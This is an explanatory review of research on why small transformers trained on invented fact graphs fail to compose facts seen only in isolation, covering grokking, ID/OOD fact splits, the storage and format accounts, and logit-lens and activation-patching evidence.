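# Does where a transformer stores its facts explain why it cannot combine facts seen only in isolation?

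## The two-hop task, and why a fact's layer matters

Two-hop reasoning means combining two known facts to reach a third. Anyone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle, and that Michelle was born in 1964, can work out when Barack's wife was born. Language models, which run on a neural network design called the transformer, often give both facts correctly but get the combined question wrong when they have to answer immediately. To find out why, researchers tend to train small transformers from scratch on invented facts, because with a large commercial model nobody can rule out that the combined answer appeared in its training text.

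Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, set up the version of the task that most later studies use. They generate a random graph of entities with relations between them. Each link in the graph is an atomic fact, a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack, wife, Michelle) or (Michelle, born in, 1964). When the object of one atomic fact is the subject of another, the two together imply a two-hop fact, here (Barack, wife, born in, 1964). In general:

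(h, r1, b) and (b, r2, t) together give (h, r1, r2, t)

The head entity h is where the question starts, the tail entity t is the answer, and the bridge entity b connects them. The first hop looks up b from h and r1, and the second looks up t from b and r2. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) still uses this notation and the same couple.

Every entity and relation has its own token, the unit in which a transformer reads its input. A two-hop question therefore has three tokens, h, r1 and r2, and the network must produce t as the next one. The bridge entity does not appear in the question, and the network cannot output it before answering. An atomic question has only two tokens, so "born in" comes second in the question about Michelle and third in the question about Barack's wife.

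### Layers and their weights

A decoder transformer, the kind used in GPT-2 and its successors, first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The network's layers then update these vectors one after another. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the network compares the hidden state at the final position with the embeddings of all tokens and outputs the best match. Because information moves only from left to right, the hidden state at "wife" can depend on "Barack" and "wife" but not on "born in", which makes it a natural place for the network to represent Michelle.

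The main network of Wang and colleagues has 8 layers. Each layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these store the facts. Suppose training has stored (Michelle, born in, 1964) only in layer 2. The network can still answer the atomic question, because layer 2 combines Michelle's embedding with "born in" to get 1964, and the remaining layers pass the result upwards. Now suppose that, for the two-hop question, the network needs layers 1 to 5 to work out that Barack's wife is Michelle. The lookup of her birth year can then begin only at layer 6. Layer 2 ran before the network had identified Michelle, and layers 6 to 8 do not hold the fact, so the network cannot retrieve the birth year it has stored.

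Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) state in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that the first fact must sit in an earlier block of the network than the second. According to the storage account, which Wang and colleagues proposed, facts seen only in isolation fail this requirement because the upper layers hold no copy of them. Here, "lower" and "upper" mean before and after the point where the network has found the bridge entity, about layer 5 of 8.

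*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) calculates how many bits a second copy of each fact adds. For N people and R relations, memorizing the answer to every two-hop question separately takes about N × R² × log N bits. A lookup function f that can run twice, as in f(f(Barack, wife), born in), takes only N × R × log N, because both hops use the same table. A transformer that runs once from bottom to top cannot go back and call f again, but it can learn a pair of functions, f2(f1(Barack, wife), born in), with f1 in the lower layers and f2 in the upper ones. This stores each fact twice, but with the 17 relations in the paper's data, it takes only about an eighth as many bits as memorizing every two-hop answer. Johnston and colleagues note that a transformer could learn many other schemes too.

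Writing out the middle step avoids the problem. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a fictional Russ, whose wife Hay was born in a city named Showing. A model that reasons step by step first writes that Russ's spouse is Hay. "Hay" is then an input token, so it passes through every layer, including layer 2, when the network computes the next word. This is why chain of thought, in which a model writes its reasoning before its answer, can succeed with a single copy of each fact.

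Johnston and colleagues found some support for this difference. They estimated how much information their trained networks held, and the estimates were consistent with the networks storing each fact twice when they answered directly and once when they wrote out the middle step. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison assumes that a transformer can store about 2 bits per weight, and their own networks reached only about 1.6 on single facts.

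### ID facts, OOD facts and the two ways to split them

To test whether a network has learned to combine facts in general, researchers keep some atomic facts out of all two-hop training examples. The network sees these out-of-distribution (OOD) facts only in isolation. In-distribution (ID) facts are atomic facts that may also be used in two-hop training examples. The network trains on every ID and OOD fact, plus a random portion of the two-hop facts that follow from pairs of ID facts. The ratio φ is the number of these two-hop examples divided by the number of ID facts.

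Each hop can use either kind of fact, so there are four types of two-hop question. If (Barack, wife, Michelle) is an ID fact and (Michelle, born in, 1964) is an OOD fact, then "In what year was Barack's wife born?" is an ID-OOD question. The numbers below follow from a common setting where 2,000 entities have 20 facts each and 5% of the 40,000 facts are OOD.

| Question type | First hop | Second hop | Approximate number |
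|---|---|---|---|
| ID-ID | ID fact | ID fact | 722,000 |
| OOD-ID | OOD fact | ID fact | 38,000 |
| ID-OOD | ID fact | OOD fact | 38,000 |
| OOD-OOD | OOD fact | OOD fact | 2,000 |

Wang and colleagues tested only the first and last types, using ID-ID questions left out of training. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, added the two mixed types, which make it possible to tell which hop fails.

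The split is between facts, not entities. Michelle's birth year may be an OOD fact, but nearly all of her 19 other facts will be ID. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of split, with 273,600 two-hop training examples over 2,000 entities (φ = 7.2). Each example has one bridge entity, so an average entity is the bridge in about 137 examples. The network therefore gets plenty of practice at finding Michelle as a middle step and then looking up, say, her employer or home town, but it never has to look up her birth year that way during training.

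Other studies split by entity. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, build two graphs that share 50 relations but no entities. Each graph has 500 entities with 10 facts apiece. The model trains on all 10,000 atomic facts and on 10,000 two-hop examples from the first graph only. The OOD questions come from the second graph. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, use the same pair of graphs. Under this split, no entity in an OOD question appears in a two-hop training example, whether as head, bridge or tail. Fu and colleagues say their design follows the protocol of Wang and colleagues, but that 2024 experiment divided the facts of a single graph.

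So "OOD" means different things in the two designs. With a split by fact, an OOD second hop requires a lookup the network has not practised, on an entity it has often handled as a bridge. With a split by entity, the network has not practised using the entity as a bridge either. It might fail this second test because the upper layers lack the fact, or because it has never learned to pass that entity from one hop to the next in a usable form, and the failure alone does not show which. Passing the second test is therefore stronger evidence of generalization than passing the first. The two-graph design also has no OOD-ID or ID-OOD questions, since no chain of facts crosses from one graph to the other, and it offers less practice, with φ at 2 in the training set of Fu and colleagues.

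Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) use OOD in a third way in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They normally train on no two-hop examples and call every two-hop question OOD, so accuracy in that setting measures something different from accuracy in either of the other two.

### Grokking

A network that fits its training examples may have memorized each two-hop answer without learning to combine facts. In some tasks, a general solution appears only after training has continued far beyond the point of a perfect fit. This delayed generalization is called grokking, a term that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Grokking* using small arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, a transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible equations. It got almost all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign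 of generalizing until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to do as well on the other half.

The effect also occurs outside transformers. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in ridge regression, a simple linear method. The model fits the training data early, generalizes poorly for a long time, and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small error on new data. They also showed that the choice of training settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

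A poor score on new two-hop questions is therefore hard to interpret unless training has run for a very long time. Wang and colleagues found grokking on ID-ID questions, so OOD accuracy is worth examining only in networks that have already grokked those questions or had ample time to do so.

### Two ways to look inside

To find out in which layer a network finds the bridge entity, researchers need to read its hidden states. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, which does this with the network's own output step. Normally, the network compares only its last hidden state with all token embeddings. With the logit lens, researchers apply the same comparison to a hidden state from the middle of the network and see which token scores highest. For "Barack, wife, born in", they might take the hidden state at "wife" after layer 5. If the top token is "Michelle", the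 network has probably completed the first hop by then.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tracked token probabilities layer by layer in an 8-layer network. At the position of r1, the bridge entity had a high probability by layer 5. At the position of r2, the relation token's probability fell after layer 5, while the answer's rose.

The network does not always use a bridge entity that can be read with the lens. Ye and colleagues applied the lens to a network that had only memorized its training examples and could not yet answer new two-hop questions. When the first hop was an ID fact, the correct bridge entity already ranked first 92.1% of the time. The lens can also miss information, as nostalgebraist noted, because a hidden state may carry it in a form that does not resemble any output token.

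Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in its internal values. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers run the network on a first prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and save its internal values. They then run it on a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but replace a chosen internal value with the one saved from the first run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that value carries information about which landmark the prompt concerns. Because both prompts are about the location of a landmark, the test does not detect the parts of the network that handle what they have in common.

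On two-hop questions, the method can show what a hidden state contains as well as whether it matters. Suppose we take the hidden state at "wife" from the question about Barack's wife's birth year and insert it at the same layer into a question about the employer of Alice's son, at the position of "son". If the network then outputs Michelle's employer, the inserted state must have represented Michelle in a form that later layers could use with a different relation. Ye and colleagues count a patch as successful only if the network outputs exactly this answer. Wang and colleagues use a looser criterion, inserting a state from a slightly altered question and counting how often the prediction changes at all. This measures how strongly the answer depends on the state, and they use the logit lens to find out what the state represents.

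Where the patched state goes also matters. Lin and colleagues replace b in the atomic question (b, r2) with the hidden state that results from (h, r1). This tests whether the first hop's representation of the bridge entity works in place of the ordinary input for that entity. A network could pass the test of Ye and colleagues and fail this one, because the upper layers may be able to use a form of "Michelle" that the lower layers have never had to process.

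## The 2024 experiment that produced the storage explanation

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether more training would teach a transformer to combine facts in a single pass, or whether its design prevented this.

The main graph is the size used earlier to count the question types, with 2,000 entities, 20 facts about each, and 5% of the facts OOD. It has 200 relations, and its objects are random, so no fact carries a hint about any other. A real person's employer is some evidence of where she lives, but a network that lacks Michelle's birth year in this graph cannot work it out from the other 19 facts about her.

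The 8-layer network follows the design of GPT-2, with 12 attention heads per layer and hidden states of 768 numbers. The loss, the error that training reduces, measures only how well the network predicts the final entity of each example. In a two-hop example, training therefore rewards the network for producing t but not b.

### Training far past a perfect fit

At φ = 7.2, the training set contained 38,000 ID facts, 2,000 OOD facts and 273,600 two-hop examples. After about 14,000 steps, the network got more than 99% of both the atomic facts and the two-hop examples right. Its accuracy on new ID-ID questions had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it kept rising and came close to 100% after about 700,000 steps, roughly 50 times as many.

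Accuracy on OOD-OOD questions stayed at zero even when Wang and colleagues extended the run to 2 million steps. With 512 examples per step, that is about 3,300 passes through the training set, so each OOD fact had appeared in isolation thousands of times.

Others have reproduced the failure. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of the same size and found that accuracy on its 1,987 OOD-OOD questions stayed near chance throughout training. Venuto and Venuto used a much smaller and denser graph, with 200 entities and 20 relations, and their model scored near zero when trained on the unmodified training set.

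Training on more two-hop examples did not help either. Wang and colleagues varied φ from 3.6 to 18.0 and found that a higher ratio made the network generalize to new ID-ID questions sooner. At φ = 18.0, it answered 96.7% of them correctly before it had finished fitting the training data, so the delay known as grokking had almost disappeared. The network had trained on 684,000 two-hop examples, about 95% of all ID-ID combinations in the graph, but it still answered no OOD-OOD questions correctly.

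More data did not raise OOD accuracy either. With φ fixed at 9.0, graphs of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities gave much the same curves when plotted against passes through the data, and OOD accuracy was zero for all of them.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks of 24 and 36 layers, which learned in fewer steps but did no better on OOD questions. The plots for these networks in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the conference version of the paper, stop at about 30,000 steps or earlier. That is long enough for the network to generalize on ID-ID questions at φ = 18.0, but at φ = 5.4 it is a small fraction of the steps the 8-layer network would need. The claim that size makes no difference therefore rests on much shorter runs than the one about training time.

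### The path through the network

Wang and colleagues examined a network trained at φ = 9.0 to see how it answers ID-ID questions. They analyzed 300 two-hop examples from its training set, combining the logit lens with a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing.

To test the hidden state at "wife" in "Barack, wife, born in", for example, Wang and colleagues replaced it with the state from a question that has a different relation in that position, such as "mother", and a different answer. A state's causal strength is the share of the 300 questions on which the swap changes the prediction, from 0 to 1. They measured it for layers 1 to 7 at all three positions. They also tested how one hidden state affects another in a higher layer by checking whether the swap changes the higher state's top token under the logit lens.

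After grokking, most of these connections were weak. Once Wang and colleagues had discarded those, the generalizing circuit that remained had three parts:

| Layers | Position | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | r1 | h and r1 | b |
| 1 to 5 | r2 | r2 | r2, unchanged |
| 6 to 8 | r2 | b and r2 | t |

By layer 5, the logit lens decodes the state at "wife" as Michelle, and swapping that state changes the answer. The state at "Barack" has little influence by then, because the network has already moved the relevant information one position to the right. At "born in", the lens decodes only the relation itself. Changing h or r1 in the question does not change this result, which suggests that the second hop has not begun. That hop takes place in the last three layers, where attention brings Michelle over from the neighbouring position and the network looks up her birth year.

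Wang and colleagues also followed the circuit as it formed. When the network had just fitted its training data, the lens already ranked b high at the position of r1, but swapping that state had very little effect on the answer. This effect grew strongly during grokking, as did the rank of r2 at its own position after layer 5. They interpret this to mean that the network first memorized each answer as a direct link from (h, r1, r2) to t, then slowly built the second hop in its upper layers.

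The network represents Michelle early, without using her, because the representation is at first a by-product of learning the atomic fact. The hidden state at "wife" cannot depend on "born in", which comes after it, so it is the same as in the atomic question "Barack, wife", which trains the network to output Michelle from that position. The same holds for OOD facts, because the network trains on all atomic facts.

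A variant of the experiment shows that the state at r1 later becomes more than a by-product, because the network puts information there that only the second hop requires. Wang and colleagues gave each entity two tokens, like a first and a last name, with many entities sharing each name. Answering an atomic question requires only the first name at the position of r1, since the network produces the last name one step later. The second hop, however, requires identifying the exact entity. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, to try to read the bridge entity's last name from the state at r1 after layer 5. The probe's accuracy rose as grokking progressed and eventually became perfect. Grokking took longer in this variant, and OOD accuracy remained at zero.

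### Why the network gives up memorizing

A network that has memorized its training set makes almost no errors on it, so it is not obvious why further training should build a different mechanism. Wang and colleagues take their answer from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. It depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that researchers add to the loss:

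total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ for their size, and α for the strength of the penalty. The first term keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answers, which usually takes larger weights. The second term penalizes large weights. A circuit is efficient if it can produce a given level of confidence with small weights.

Varma and colleagues argue that grokking needs two circuits that both fit the training data. The generalizing circuit forms more slowly than the memorizing one but is more efficient, so once it exists, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the other. They illustrated this with a simulation of two fixed lookup tables in which training adjusts only the strength of each. The simulation reproduced the delayed improvement of grokking. When they made the generalizing table the less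 efficient one, its strength never grew. When they let both tables strengthen at the same speed, the delay disappeared.

For two-hop questions, Wang and colleagues estimate each circuit's efficiency by counting the facts it has to store. The memorizing circuit stores every atomic fact and every two-hop example. The generalizing circuit stores the atomic facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of each fact used as a second hop in training. It therefore stores at most two copies of each of the 40,000 atomic facts, however many two-hop examples there are.

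| φ | Two-hop training examples | Items to store when memorizing | Most items the circuit can need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | 80,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 80,000 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 80,000 |

Memorizing requires storing almost four times as many items as the generalizing circuit does at φ = 7.2, and nine times as many at φ = 18.0. This fits the much faster generalization that Wang and colleagues saw at φ = 18.0.

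The count also explains why a larger graph did not speed up grokking. With N atomic facts, 95% of them in-distribution, memorizing takes N + 0.95φN items and the circuit takes at most 2N. If the circuit takes the full 2N, the ratio of the first to the second is (1 + 0.95φ)/2, which does not depend on N.

Varma and colleagues had tied grokking to dataset size. They argued that each new example makes memorizing less efficient but doesn't affect the general solution, so above some critical size the general solution should be more efficient. Wang and colleagues present their result as a correction of this idea, but the two are compatible. In an arithmetic puzzle, a general solution covers new equations without storing anything more, whereas new entities bring new facts that any circuit has to store.

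The efficiency argument also predicts that stronger weight decay should speed up grokking. Wang and colleagues found that it did when they tried values of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. Still, the number of facts is only a stand-in for efficiency. They did not measure the size of the weights behind each circuit, and the count is based on the assumption that a two-hop answer takes as much capacity to store as an atomic fact.

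### From the circuit to the missing copies

The storage account follows from the circuit and the efficiency argument together. For the network trained at φ = 7.2, it goes like this:

1. The network has b in hand only after about layer 5. It must carry out the second hop in the layers above, so the weights of those layers have to contain the fact (b, r2, t).
2. An ID fact serves as the second hop in 7.2 training examples on average, which is 273,600 divided by 38,000. A copy in the upper layers helps with all of them, so training has a reason to build one.
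3. An OOD fact never serves as a second hop in training. The network meets it only as an atomic question, which the lower layers can already answer.
4. A second copy of an OOD fact would therefore do nothing to reduce the prediction loss, while weight decay would penalize any extra weights it took up. The network can fit all its training data with 78,000 stored items, and the 2,000 further copies would bring no benefit.
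5. When a test question needs an OOD fact as its second hop, the lower layers find the bridge entity, but the upper layers have no entry for the fact.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the design of the transformer, in which layers cannot share what they store. They report that a network whose lower and upper halves share weights learns to answer out-of-distribution questions.

Step 3 tacitly assumes that the network stores OOD facts in its lower layers. An atomic question passes through all eight layers, so a single copy of the fact would be enough to answer it, whichever layer held that copy. If the copy were in the upper layers, it might be available for the second hop. Wang and colleagues report in a footnote that in OOD-OOD questions, too, the state at r1 after layer 5 encodes b, and the state at r2 encodes r2. The first hop of such a question is an OOD fact, and the state at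 r1 is the same as in the atomic question, so the network must have retrieved the fact by layer 5. This places OOD facts in the lower layers, but it does not rule out a further copy higher up.

If the storage explanation is right, the network should also fail on some ID-ID questions. The two-hop training examples are a random sample, so by chance a few ID facts never appear in them as a second hop. If the number of appearances roughly follows a Poisson distribution, this should happen to about 28 of the 38,000 ID facts at φ = 7.2 and to about 1,000 at φ = 3.6. Training would not cause the upper layers to store these facts either, so the network should fail on questions that need them as a second hop. Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy on these questions separately, and at φ = 7.2 the questions are too rare to noticeably lower a near-perfect score.

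Wang and colleagues found further support in a task where the network compares two entities, such as saying which of two people is younger. The data cover 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and 10% of these facts are OOD. The network again needed training far beyond a perfect fit, but this time it also learned to answer questions about OOD facts. Its lower layers look up the two ages in parallel, each at the position of its own entity, and its upper layers only compare them. One copy of each fact in the lower layers is therefore enough, so the storage account correctly predicts success. The format account also predicts success, because neither lookup depends on the result of the other. Both start from an ordinary entity token, the form in which the network learned the facts.

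### A missing fact or an unreadable bridge

Wang and colleagues observed that the network fails on OOD-OOD questions, that it answers ID-ID questions through the circuit, and that b and r2 are both present after layer 5 even when it fails. They inferred that the upper layers hold no copy of the OOD facts. They report no experiment that searches the upper layers for those facts, or adds them there to see whether the failure goes away. Their statement that the facts are "simply not stored in the upper layers" is a conclusion from the efficiency argument, which holds that training has no incentive to store them there but does not demonstrate that they are absent. Venuto and Venuto accordingly describe the mismatch between the circuit and the way the network encounters OOD facts as "previously hypothesized".

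The observations also fit the exposure account, which holds that a model can use a fact as a second hop only if it saw the fact in that role during training. OOD facts never appeared in that role, so both accounts predict the same failure. The storage account adds a reason for the failure, which is that the fact is stored in some parts of the network but not in others.

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the format account, attributing the failure to a "representational mismatch" and citing Wang and colleagues for this explanation. On their reading, the lower layers output a representation of Michelle that training has not taught the deeper layers to take as input. This differs from the claim in the 2024 paper. If the format account were right, an extra copy of her birth year in the upper layers might not help, since the network could not use the bridge entity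 to find it.

The way Wang and colleagues divided the facts counts against this explanation, although they do not make this point themselves. Even if Michelle's birth year is an OOD fact, about 18 of her other 19 facts will be ID facts, so she is still the bridge in about 130 training examples. In each one, the upper layers have to identify her from the state at r1 and look up a fact about her. After grokking, the network also does this almost perfectly on ID-ID questions it never trained on, including ones where Michelle is the bridge, so the upper layers can evidently use her representation at r1.

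The relation also appears often in training. Each of the 200 relations appears in about 190 ID facts, so "born in" is the second relation in nearly 1,400 training examples. The upper layers have therefore been trained on Michelle and on "born in", but never on the two together. Because the graph is random, Michelle's birth year can't be inferred from her employer or from other people's birth years. The upper layers need the fact itself, which makes a missing fact a more likely cause of the failure than an unreadable bridge entity.

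He and colleagues split their data the same way, into 38,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts over 2,000 entities, so the objection also applies to their explanation in their own setting.

The argument depends on the split by fact, which later papers sometimes misdescribe. Zhang and Chen write that only some entities served as bridges in Wang and colleagues' training examples, and that the network failed on questions whose bridge entity had never served as one in training. This description does not fit the 2024 graph. It fits Zhang and Chen's own two-graph data, where the format account remains a serious candidate.

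One version of the format account remains possible even for the 2024 graph. In OOD-OOD questions, the first hop is also an OOD fact. The upper layers have learned to use the state that represents Michelle when an ID fact produces it. An OOD fact might produce a slightly different state that the upper layers cannot use, even though the logit lens still identifies Michelle in it. The network would then fail even if the second fact were stored in the right place. The mixed questions that Ye and colleagues added can distinguish a problem with this state from a problem with where the second fact is stored.

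## Testing the first and second hop separately

When a network fails on an OOD-OOD question, either hop could have failed. Questions with only one OOD fact test the hops separately. If the storage account is right, the first hop should work with any fact, because the lower layers hold all of them, while the second should work only with ID facts, because the upper layers hold only those.

The version of the format account that is still consistent with the 2024 evidence predicts nearly the reverse. In this version, an OOD fact in the first hop produces a state for Michelle that the upper layers cannot use. OOD-ID questions should therefore fail, while ID-OOD questions could succeed if the upper layers store the second fact.

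| Question type | Storage account | Format account, for OOD first hops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-ID | success | success | success |
| OOD-ID | success | failure | success, but late |
| ID-OOD | failure | success possible | failure |
| OOD-OOD | failure | failure | failure |

Ye and colleagues used a network and a graph of the same size as in the 2024 experiment, again at φ = 7.2, and trained for up to three weeks. They describe three phases, in which the network first memorized its training examples, then learned to answer new ID-ID questions, and much later OOD-ID questions. It failed on ID-OOD and OOD-OOD questions throughout, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues reproduced in 2026.

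The failure on ID-OOD questions is the more informative of the two mixed results. "Barack, wife, employer" and "Barack, wife, born in" produce exactly the same hidden states up to and including "wife". If the network outputs the correct employer but not the correct birth year, the state at "wife" cannot be the cause, so the error must arise when the network combines that state with "born in".

The storage account does not predict the delay on OOD-ID questions. In the second phase of training, the lower layers could already retrieve the first fact and the upper layers already held the second, but the network still could not combine them. The format account was right about these questions during that phase.

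### Keeping a fact out of the second-hop role

OOD facts never serve as first or second hops in training. To find out which omission matters, Ye and colleagues kept some ID facts out of the second hop but still used them in the first. For example, the training set might ask where Michelle's employer has its headquarters, but never who employs Barack's wife.

The network consistently failed questions that needed one of these facts as the second hop. Its performance on other questions did not drop, even when the same facts were the first hop.

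Ye and colleagues first ran this test on a training set that contained two-hop examples but no atomic facts. The network might have failed simply because no training example required it to output Michelle's employer, so it had never learned to give that answer. They then repeated the test with all the atomic facts in the training set and saw the same failure, which rules out that explanation. They give no accuracy figures for the repeat.

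The storage account already implied this result, since it predicts failure for the few ID facts that by chance never appear as a second hop. Ye and colleagues kept facts out of the second hop on purpose. Their result also shows that "seen only in isolation" describes the problem too broadly, because a fact can appear in many two-hop training examples and still be unusable as a second hop.

How often a fact appears as the second hop in training also matters. If these appearances roughly follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 7.2, about 7% of ID facts have three or fewer and about 6% have twelve or more. Ye and colleagues took a checkpoint from early in the second phase, when accuracy was about 50%, and grouped test questions by how often their second fact had filled that role in training. Accuracy was higher for facts that had appeared more often. The paper is inconsistent about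 whether these were ID-ID or OOD-ID questions, but the second fact was an ID fact in both cases. If the storage account is right, the pattern arises because each training example that needs a fact in the upper layers increases the incentive to store it there.

Ye and colleagues also trained a network on 120,000 three-hop questions, using a smaller graph with 1,000 entities, 8,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts. The network learned to answer new questions made only of ID facts. Of the seven question types that included an OOD fact, it improved significantly only on the type with an OOD fact in the first hop and ID facts in the other two.

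### Learning the facts from two-hop examples alone

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues left out all the atomic facts, so no training example gave "Michelle" as the answer to "Barack, wife". The network still learned to answer new ID-ID questions, although it took considerably longer than a network also trained on the ID facts.

This is possible because different first hops can lead to the same entity. Suppose Barack's wife, Michelle, has a brother, Craig. "Barack, wife" and "Craig, sister" then have the same answer whenever the same relation follows them. From a few training examples of this, a network can learn to treat the two beginnings as interchangeable and carry an answer over from one to the other, without learning that the person in the middle is called Michelle.

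In this experiment, the upper layers had no atomic fact to copy, so they must have learned their facts from two-hop answers. This suggests that the second "copy" of a fact in the storage account is learned separately, since training has no step that transfers a fact from the lower layers to the upper ones. It is then less surprising that thousands of repetitions of an atomic question do not improve the second hop.

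Atomic facts speed up learning because training on them changes states that two-hop questions also use. Training on the atomic question pushes the state at "wife" towards one from which the network can output "Michelle", and training on "Craig, sister" does the same to the state at "sister". The two states therefore have something in common before the network has learned to use either for a second hop.

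Ye and colleagues tested this explanation by removing a subset of ID facts from the atomic training examples while keeping the two-hop examples that used them as first hops. The network still learned to answer the missing atomic questions, at the same time as it learned to answer new ID-ID questions. So a network can learn to answer an atomic question from two-hop examples that use the fact as the first hop, because the atomic question and the first hop use the same hidden state. The second hop has no such shared state, because the network applies "born in" to an input token when it follows "Michelle", but to a state computed by the lower layers when it follows "Barack, wife".

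### A readable bridge entity and a usable one

Ye and colleagues looked for the bridge entity inside the network to explain why OOD-ID questions take so long. They used their strict form of patching, which counts a patch as successful only if the network gives exactly the answer that the inserted bridge entity implies. The patches worked mainly at the position of r1 in the middle layers, and during the memorization phase they almost never worked anywhere. For further study, Ye and colleagues chose the state at r1 after layer 5, where the 2024 circuit also holds the bridge entity.

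They then measured how often they could read the correct bridge entity from this state, first with the ordinary logit lens and then with a method they call full-run probing. In full-run probing, they inserted the state at the same position in a randomly chosen question and let the remaining layers process it before reading out a token. The table gives the success rates in percent. An ID or OOD bridge is a bridge entity that the network reached through an ID or OOD fact.

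| Method | Bridge | Memorization | ID-ID phase | OOD-ID phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | ID | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Logit lens | OOD | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| Full-run probing | ID | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Full-run probing | OOD | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

In the second phase, before the network had learned to answer OOD-ID questions, the lens decoded the right bridge entity after an OOD first hop 81.3% of the time. Evidently, the network can't always look up Michelle's employer from a state, even when the lens can read "Michelle" from it.

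Ye and colleagues see no significant difference between ID and OOD bridges in this phase. Full-run probing supports this, with scores of 99.9% for ID and 98.6% for OOD, but the lens shows a gap of 17.5 points. Full-run probing is a weak test because it nearly repeats the atomic question. The network has trained on "Barack, wife" as an atomic question, so its remaining layers should be able to turn the state at "wife" into "Michelle". The lower OOD score with the lens suggests that the OOD states still differed somewhat from the ID states after layer 5.

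A simple calculation shows how a state can be readable but unusable. The usual measure of how closely two vectors u and v point in the same direction is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. If the token embeddings were random directions of equal length, a state with a cosine of only 0.3 to the embedding of "Michelle" would almost certainly have "Michelle" as its top token. Two such states could have a cosine of just 0.09 with each other if they shared only that component. The lens would give "Michelle" for both, but an upper layer that had learned to respond to one might not respond to the other.

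Ye and colleagues therefore compared the states with each other instead of with the tokens. In their graph, each entity is the object of about 20 facts, on average 19 ID and one OOD, so Michelle has about 19 ID states and one OOD state, each from a different first hop. The ID cohesion score is the average cosine between an entity's ID states and their centre. The OOD alignment score is the average cosine between its OOD states and that centre.

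Cohesion rose with accuracy on ID-ID questions, and alignment began to rise later, with accuracy on OOD-ID questions. Plots for one entity show the same sequence. Its states were scattered during memorization, then the ID states gathered into a tight cluster, and the OOD states joined them in the third phase. This explains the delay that the storage account did not predict. The upper layers learn to look up facts from the ID cluster, so an OOD first hop becomes useful only when its state has moved into that cluster.

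Two measures can rise together without one causing the other, and Ye and colleagues treat clustering as necessary but not sufficient. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger network with about 1.5 billion weights, cohesion no longer tracked ID-ID accuracy. The states clustered early, but the second hop took longer to learn. The link between alignment and OOD-ID accuracy held up better. Both fluctuated a great deal in the larger network, and they fluctuated together, which is less likely to be a coincidence than a single shared rise.

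### Why OOD states join the cluster

Ye and colleagues suspected that ID facts cause the OOD states to align with the ID states. To test this, they trained three networks on the same total number of atomic facts, with ID facts making up 80%, 50% or 30% of the total. All three networks learned to answer new ID-ID questions. Only the network with 80% ID facts learned to answer OOD-ID questions, and alignment rose only in that network.

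With 80% ID facts, an entity has about 16 ID states and four OOD states. With 50% it has ten of each, and with 30% it has six ID states and 14 OOD states. It makes sense that a minority would conform to the format of a large majority more readily than the reverse. But Ye and colleagues also held φ constant, so the network with the fewest ID facts trained on well under half as many two-hop examples as the one with the most. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the share of ID facts from the effect of the total amount of two-hop training.

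Removing all the ID facts from the atomic examples gave a clearer result. The network then trained only on OOD atomic facts and two-hop examples made from ID facts, and its accuracy on OOD-ID questions stayed near chance. From the OOD facts, the network learned to produce states from which it could output the bridge entity, but those states did not work in the second hop.

With the same kind of training set, Ye and colleagues also tested whether the network could answer atomic questions about the ID facts it had seen only in two-hop examples. It got some right at first, but its accuracy then fell while its accuracy on new ID-ID questions kept rising. The network had shifted to internal states that worked for the second hop but no longer produced the bridge entity's name. A bridge entity can therefore be usable in the second hop without being readable, and can also be readable without being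 usable.

The fall contrasts with the earlier test, in which the network recovered the missing atomic facts. There, Ye and colleagues had removed only some of the ID facts. The remaining ID facts with the same object kept each entity's cluster in a region from which the network could still output the entity's name.

### The exposure account

Ye and colleagues conclude from these experiments that the second hop needs a "query-level training match", which is the exposure account. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) similarly reports that models combine facts only for entities that appeared in combined training examples.

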